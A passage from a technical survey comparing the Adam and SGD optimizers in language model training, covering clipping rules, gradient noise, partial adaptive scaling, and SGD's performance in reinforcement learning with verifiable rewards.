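Δ/(ηK) + ρσ/(α√B K) + √α ρσ/√B + Lη + Lη/α,

where α = 1 − β is the weight of the newest gradient in the momentum average. No term falls when L or ρ rises, and both are at least as large for SignSGD as for normalized SGD. For any choice of η and α, SignSGD's bound is therefore at least as high, and the same must hold for the best choice.

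The crossover occurs because the tuned formula assumes a small α. At a batch size of 1,340 in the example, the formula would give an α of about 42 for normalized SGD and 3.7 for SignSGD, but α can't exceed 1.

The two bounds also use different gradient norms, ℓ2 for normalized SGD and ℓ1 for SignSGD. If all entries of the gradient have the same size, the ℓ1 norm is √d times the ℓ2 norm. Dividing SignSGD's bound by √d to correct for this moves the threshold for L_∞/L₂ from d^(1/3) to d, so the case in which normalized SGD always has the lower bound disappears. Zhang and colleagues link ResNet50 to that case but did not measure L_∞/L₂ for any of their networks, so the evidence for a crossover is experimental.

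### Clipping, β2 and the number of steps

The studies differ in three ways that affect how much they say about noise.

| Study | Norm clipping for SGD | β2 at small batch sizes | Comparison at equal numbers of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunstner and colleagues | No | Fixed at 0.999 | Yes on Penn Treebank, only roughly on the other text tasks |
| Srećković and colleagues | Yes, with some runs without it | Fixed at 0.95 | Yes |
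| Marek and colleagues | Not mentioned | Tuned or rescaled | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Tied to β1, with a separate check at 1 and 16 | No |

Srećković and colleagues found that SGD did as well at small batch sizes without clipping as with it, so its good results there don't depend on clipping, which gives some protection against outliers. Marek and colleagues don't mention clipping, and their SGD was competitive at a batch size of 1, where outliers should do the most damage. Rare large gradients therefore don't prevent SGD from training these models well, provided the learning rate is suitable.

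An unsuitable β2 makes Adam look worse than it is at small batch sizes, which exaggerates how much the gap narrows there. With a suitable β2, Adam matches or slightly beats SGD in most of the small-batch cases where SGD had won. Correcting β2 has little effect on the wide gaps at large batch sizes, where the usual values work well.

With a fixed token budget, larger batches mean fewer steps, which probably explains much of the widening gap between Adam and SGD. It can't explain all of it, because the gap also grew with batch size when the number of steps was the same. In those comparisons, only Adam made faster progress when larger batches reduced the gradient noise.

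### Noise as a cause and as a contributor

In the full-batch experiments, Adam outperforms SGD on transformers without gradient noise, so noise is not necessary for the gap. The gap is smallest in the small-batch experiments, where noise is greatest, which is also evidence against noise as the main cause.

Adam's advantage doesn't require gradients to be independent across iterations either. Gradients are as persistent as they can be in full-batch training, yet Adam outperformed SGD by more there than with small batches. This doesn't rule out the instability that Molybog and colleagues attributed to persistent gradients, since they observed it in models with 65 billion parameters or more, while the full-batch experiments used small models and at most a few thousand steps.

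Noise can still contribute to the gap because it slows sign-based methods at small batch sizes, which helps determine where Adam's advantage begins. Kunstner and colleagues leave open whether the noise in small-batch training is better described as heavy-tailed or Gaussian. In their experiments, Adam and sign descent performed similarly in full-batch training, but Adam did better at small batch sizes. Adam's running average of squared gradients therefore seems to help it cope with noise, although Adam's lead over SGD doesn't depend on this.

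## How much of the gap clipping closes

One way to find out why SGD does worse than Adam is to add Adam's components to SGD one at a time and measure how much of the gap each closes. If a small change closes most of it, the rest of Adam matters little in that setting. But different components can have similar effects, so closing the gap with one of them doesn't prove that Adam works the same way.

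The largest test of this kind is *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, from May 2026. It limits SGD's largest steps with two clipping rules, which allow learning rates of up to 300.

### Effective learning rates

SGD and Adam both multiply an averaged gradient by an effective learning rate. For SGD this is the learning rate η, and for Adam it is η/(√v_t + ε), which differs between coordinates. The researchers compared the two on a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model, trained on C4 for 5,000 steps with batches of about 524,000 tokens.

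The best learning rate was 0.003 for Adam and 0.5 for SGD, which diverged at higher rates. Adam divides its learning rate by √v_t, which was tiny because the gradients were very small. A √v_t of 3 × 10⁻⁶, for example, turns 0.003 into an effective learning rate of 1,000. Averaged over each layer, Adam's effective learning rates were between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training, two to four orders of magnitude above SGD's.

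This kind of average is higher than the typical value because coordinates with very small gradients dominate it. But SGD's updates were also more than 100 times shorter than Adam's. By the end of training, SGD had moved the parameters a distance of 34 from their starting point, compared with 1,300 for Adam.

The researchers explain the need for high learning rates by the weight-to-gradient ratio R, the length of a layer's weights divided by the length of its gradient estimate. One step of SGD without momentum at learning rate η changes the weights by a fraction η/R of their length. R averaged about 23,000, so a step at η = 0.5 changed the weights by about 0.002%. Even 5,000 such steps in the same direction would add up to only 11%. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found ratios between 1 and 1,000.

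The average ratio rose with the batch size, from 5,900 at 64 sequences to 23,000 at 2,048 and 58,000 at 65,536. If the gradient estimates were pure noise, each 32-fold increase in batch size would multiply the ratio by about 5.7. The actual factors were 3.9 and 2.5, which suggests that noise made up less of the gradient as batches grew.

The ratio can be high even when SGD doesn't need a high learning rate, because gradients are also small near a minimum, where large steps are unnecessary. A more direct test is to make larger steps possible and see whether the loss improves.

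### Two obstacles and two clipping rules

The researchers identified two irregularities that make SGD unstable at high learning rates. The gradients of whole layers sometimes spike, especially early in training, and the output layer's rows for frequent tokens have much larger gradients than its rows for rare ones.

One proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the mean squared gradient of a token's row early in training is at least proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, its row's gradient is at least about 30 times as long, apart from constant factors. The imbalance increased with batch size. This makes sense because larger batches average out more of the noise, which depends less on a token's frequency than the signal does.

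Each irregularity has its own clipping rule:

- In the output layer, if a token's row of the momentum average m_t is longer than 0.001, the rule shrinks it to that length.
- In every layer, if the root mean square of the entries in the step ηm_t exceeds a threshold τ, the rule shrinks the whole step until it equals τ.

Suppose the learning rate is 100 and a row of m_t has length 0.004. The row rule reduces the length to 0.001, so the row moves by 0.1 instead of 0.4, unless the layer rule shrinks the step further. Rows shorter than 0.001 keep the full learning rate. The threshold τ was between a tenth and a quarter of Adam's learning rate for the same model, so clipped SGD never took very large steps compared with Adam.

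Neither rule is enough by itself. With only the layer rule, SGD diverged at a learning rate of 1. With only the row rule, it reached a loss of 4.52 at that rate but diverged at 5. With both, it reached a loss of 3.24 at a learning rate of 100. The layer rule probably fails alone because it shrinks all rows by the same factor, so frequent tokens still dominate the step.

### From 130 million to 7 billion parameters

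The table gives validation losses on C4. The two larger models used batches of about a million tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Adam | SGD | Clipped SGD | Learning rate of clipped SGD | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 | 100 | 93% |
| 350 million | 7.8 billion | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 | 200 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 | 300 | 94% |
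| 7 billion | 100 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 | 300 | 96% |

For the largest model, clipping cut SGD's excess loss from 57% of Adam's loss to 2.3%. Average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tests was 57.6% with Adam, 55.2% with clipped SGD and 31.9% with SGD. The result also held for two GPT-2-style models trained on FineWeb, although clipped SGD still ended 0.26 above Adam on the smaller one.

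These percentages are measured against a weak baseline, SGD with no clipping and momentum fixed at 0.9. That baseline's gap to Adam was 1.96. Srećković and colleagues clipped SGD's gradient norm and tuned its momentum, and their gap was 0.81 on a model of similar size with equally large batches and half as many steps. Ordinary norm clipping and a better momentum value would therefore have produced some of the improvement.

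The 2% figure also understates the remaining gap. In longer runs of the 130-million-parameter model, clipped SGD needed 20.8 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.95, while Adam reached 2.94 with 10.4 billion. To reach 2.89, clipped SGD needed 52 billion tokens and Adam needed 20.8 billion. Adam therefore needed about half as much data, or less, for the same loss.

### Spikes, token differences and heavy tails

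Clipping shrinks any large gradient, whatever the cause, so its benefit doesn't show that outliers in the gradient noise were holding SGD back. Heavy-tailed noise refers to how gradients vary between batches at fixed parameters, which the experiments did not measure. The spikes appear over the course of training, while the parameters are also changing, and the imbalance in the output layer is a difference between tokens.

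The imbalance between tokens would exist even without noise. During 98% of training, the row rule clipped fewer than 100 of the 32,000 tokens. The researchers take this to mean that clipping affects only irregular gradients. But under Zipf's law, the 100 most common tokens make up nearly half of the text, so the clipped tokens could still account for much of it.

If the rule clips the same frequent tokens at most steps, it effectively gives them a lower learning rate. A row of m_t with length r above 0.001 gets an effective learning rate of 0.001η/r, which falls as the gradient grows, as in Adam. The rule would then be a simple version of Adam's scaling, with one scale per token. Recording which tokens it clips at each step would test this. If the clipped tokens changed from step to step, outliers would be a better explanation.

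The layer spikes are more likely to involve outliers, because the layer rule clipped nothing at most steps. To test whether the batch was unusual or the expected gradient had grown, one could fix the parameters just before a spike and compute the same layer's gradient on many other batches. Repeating this at several batch sizes would show whether larger batches reduce the noise as slowly as heavy tails imply.

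Some evidence suggests that step size was SGD's main problem later in training. After an unstable early phase, the clipped and unclipped updates pointed in nearly the same direction. For much of the run, clipped SGD was therefore close to ordinary SGD with a learning rate 200 times as high.

### Methods with only part of Adam's scaling

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed ACClip, found that on a small Transformer-XL, SGD with norm clipping still performed far worse than Adam, but SGD with per-coordinate clipping came close. Researchers have since studied which parts of a model need separate scales.

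Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models*, found that SignSGD with momentum matched Adam. They also tested Adalayer, a version of Adam with a single second moment for each layer. It did poorly until they gave each token's row in the output layer its own second moment. When the output layer and the normalization layers kept their adaptive scaling, training the other weight matrices with SGD worked almost as well as using Adam throughout.

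This agrees with the result on the 50-million-parameter GPT, where using Adam only for the head and normalization layers closed 83% of the gap. It also supports interpreting the row rule as a form of scaling. In both cases, the output layer seems to need separate scales for different tokens, but not for every weight within a token's row.

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, started from SGD without momentum and normalized its gradients in four ways. They trained LLaMA models on C4 and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

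| Method | 130 million parameters | 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of each entry | 40.42 | 27.95 |
| Equal length for the weights from each input | 37.67 | 21.63 |
| Equal length for the weights into each output neuron | 28.85 | 20.38 |
| Equal singular values, as in Muon | 25.25 | 18.73 |
| Equal length for each output neuron, plus momentum in the output layer | 22.57 | 16.32 |
| Adam | 23.13 | 18.77 |
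| Adam with spike clipping and momentum resets | 22.20 | 16.80 |

The sign method did worst, even though it gives every coordinate an update of the same size. Without momentum, it cannot average out noise over iterations. Normalizing by output neuron works better and gives every token's row in the output layer an update of the same length. Rotating the weights within a neuron would not affect this method, and Maes and colleagues found that such rotations did not harm Adam. Normalizing by input left some very large entries in the output layer's gradients, which made training unstable.

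Glentis and colleagues added momentum only to the output layer because its gradients were the noisiest. They estimated this noise by comparing gradients from small batches (of 32 examples, for example) with those from a much larger batch (of 512). The output layer had the highest variance for most of training, followed by the embedding. This method measures gradient noise directly, but the variance alone does not show whether the noise is heavy-tailed.

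The resulting method, SCALE, uses 35–45% of Adam's memory. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it reached a perplexity of 13.49, compared with 15.79 for Adam and 13.30 for Adam with spike clipping. However, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* reports a perplexity of 12.32 for ordinary Adam on a LLaMA model of the same size, trained on the same number of C4 tokens. The batch sizes may have differed, but 15.79 is clearly far from the best Adam can do.

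### Reinforcement learning without Adam

All these experiments train models to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead writes complete answers, a program checks them, and training makes successful answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that SGD without momentum performs about as well as AdamW in this setting.

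The experiments used two Qwen3 models and a Llama 3.1 model, trained mainly with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The tasks were mathematics, programming and RLVE, a collection of synthetic problems that get harder as the model improves. The table shows average scores on six mathematics and science tests after training on mathematics, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. RMSProp is essentially Adam without momentum.

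| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

These differences are small. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, so a single answer changes the average by 0.56 points. SGD had a clearer advantage in programming, where Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than with AdamW. In a longer run of 500 steps on RLVE, AdamW was ahead by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The results were also similar with PPO, which trains a second network to estimate rewards.

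The comparison may favor SGD, because Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B and used 0.1 in nearly all experiments, but kept AdamW's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ throughout.

They offer two reasons why Adam's components might matter less in reinforcement learning, based on measurements at step 50 of training Qwen3-1.7B with AdamW. One is that the standard deviation of √v_t across parameters was 22 times lower in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. They infer that separate learning rates for each parameter are less useful in reinforcement learning. But making every gradient 22 times smaller would lower the standard deviation by the same factor without changing the ratios between Adam's learning rates. The effective learning rates in reinforcement learning still ranged from about 0.1 to 100.

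The other reason concerns momentum. The cosine of the angle between the momentum average and the next gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that old gradients become misleading because the training data changes along with the model's answers. Noise alone could also explain the low value. The earlier model, which splits the gradient into persistent and fresh parts, gives an expected cosine of about 0.004 when ρ is 0.03. Comparing gradients from several batches at fixed parameters would distinguish between the two explanations.

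This measurement is also relevant to the Newton argument, which requires a small ρ. The persistent part of the gradient seems to be very small in reinforcement learning, yet Adam has no clear advantage there. There is only one measurement in each setting, but the results suggest that nearly independent gradients aren't enough to make Adam better than SGD.

SGD also appeared to change only 0.01% of parameters for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and 0.06–0.16% for Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, compared with 8–13% for AdamW. RMSProp changed about as many as AdamW, and SGD with momentum changed about as few as plain SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute part of the difference to Adam's scaling, which enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

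Rounding matters because these models use bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight can disappear in this format. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008, or roughly 80 full AdamW steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. SGD's steps were even smaller because its learning rate of 0.1 was at the low end of AdamW's effective rates, which were mostly between 1 and 10. SGD reached a similar reward at a learning rate of 1, which would probably have changed more parameters.

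The exact percentages are uncertain too. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a parameter as changed only if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) considers a fixed threshold unreliable because the spacing between bfloat16 numbers depends on their size. Near 0.001, neighboring numbers are 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so the threshold misses the smallest possible change. Using a count suited to the format, the paper found that reinforcement learning left 54% and 80% of the weights unchanged in two models, while supervised fine-tuning left 2.8% unchanged in another. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarizes its explanation as a combination of small steps, the structure of the pretrained model and rounding.

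SGD may have done well partly because these runs started from trained models and mostly lasted a few hundred steps, not only because they used reinforcement learning. SGD also came close to Adam when fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2. Comparing tuned SGD and AdamW on supervised fine-tuning of the same Qwen3 models would show how much of SGD's performance depends on the type of training and how much on the starting point.
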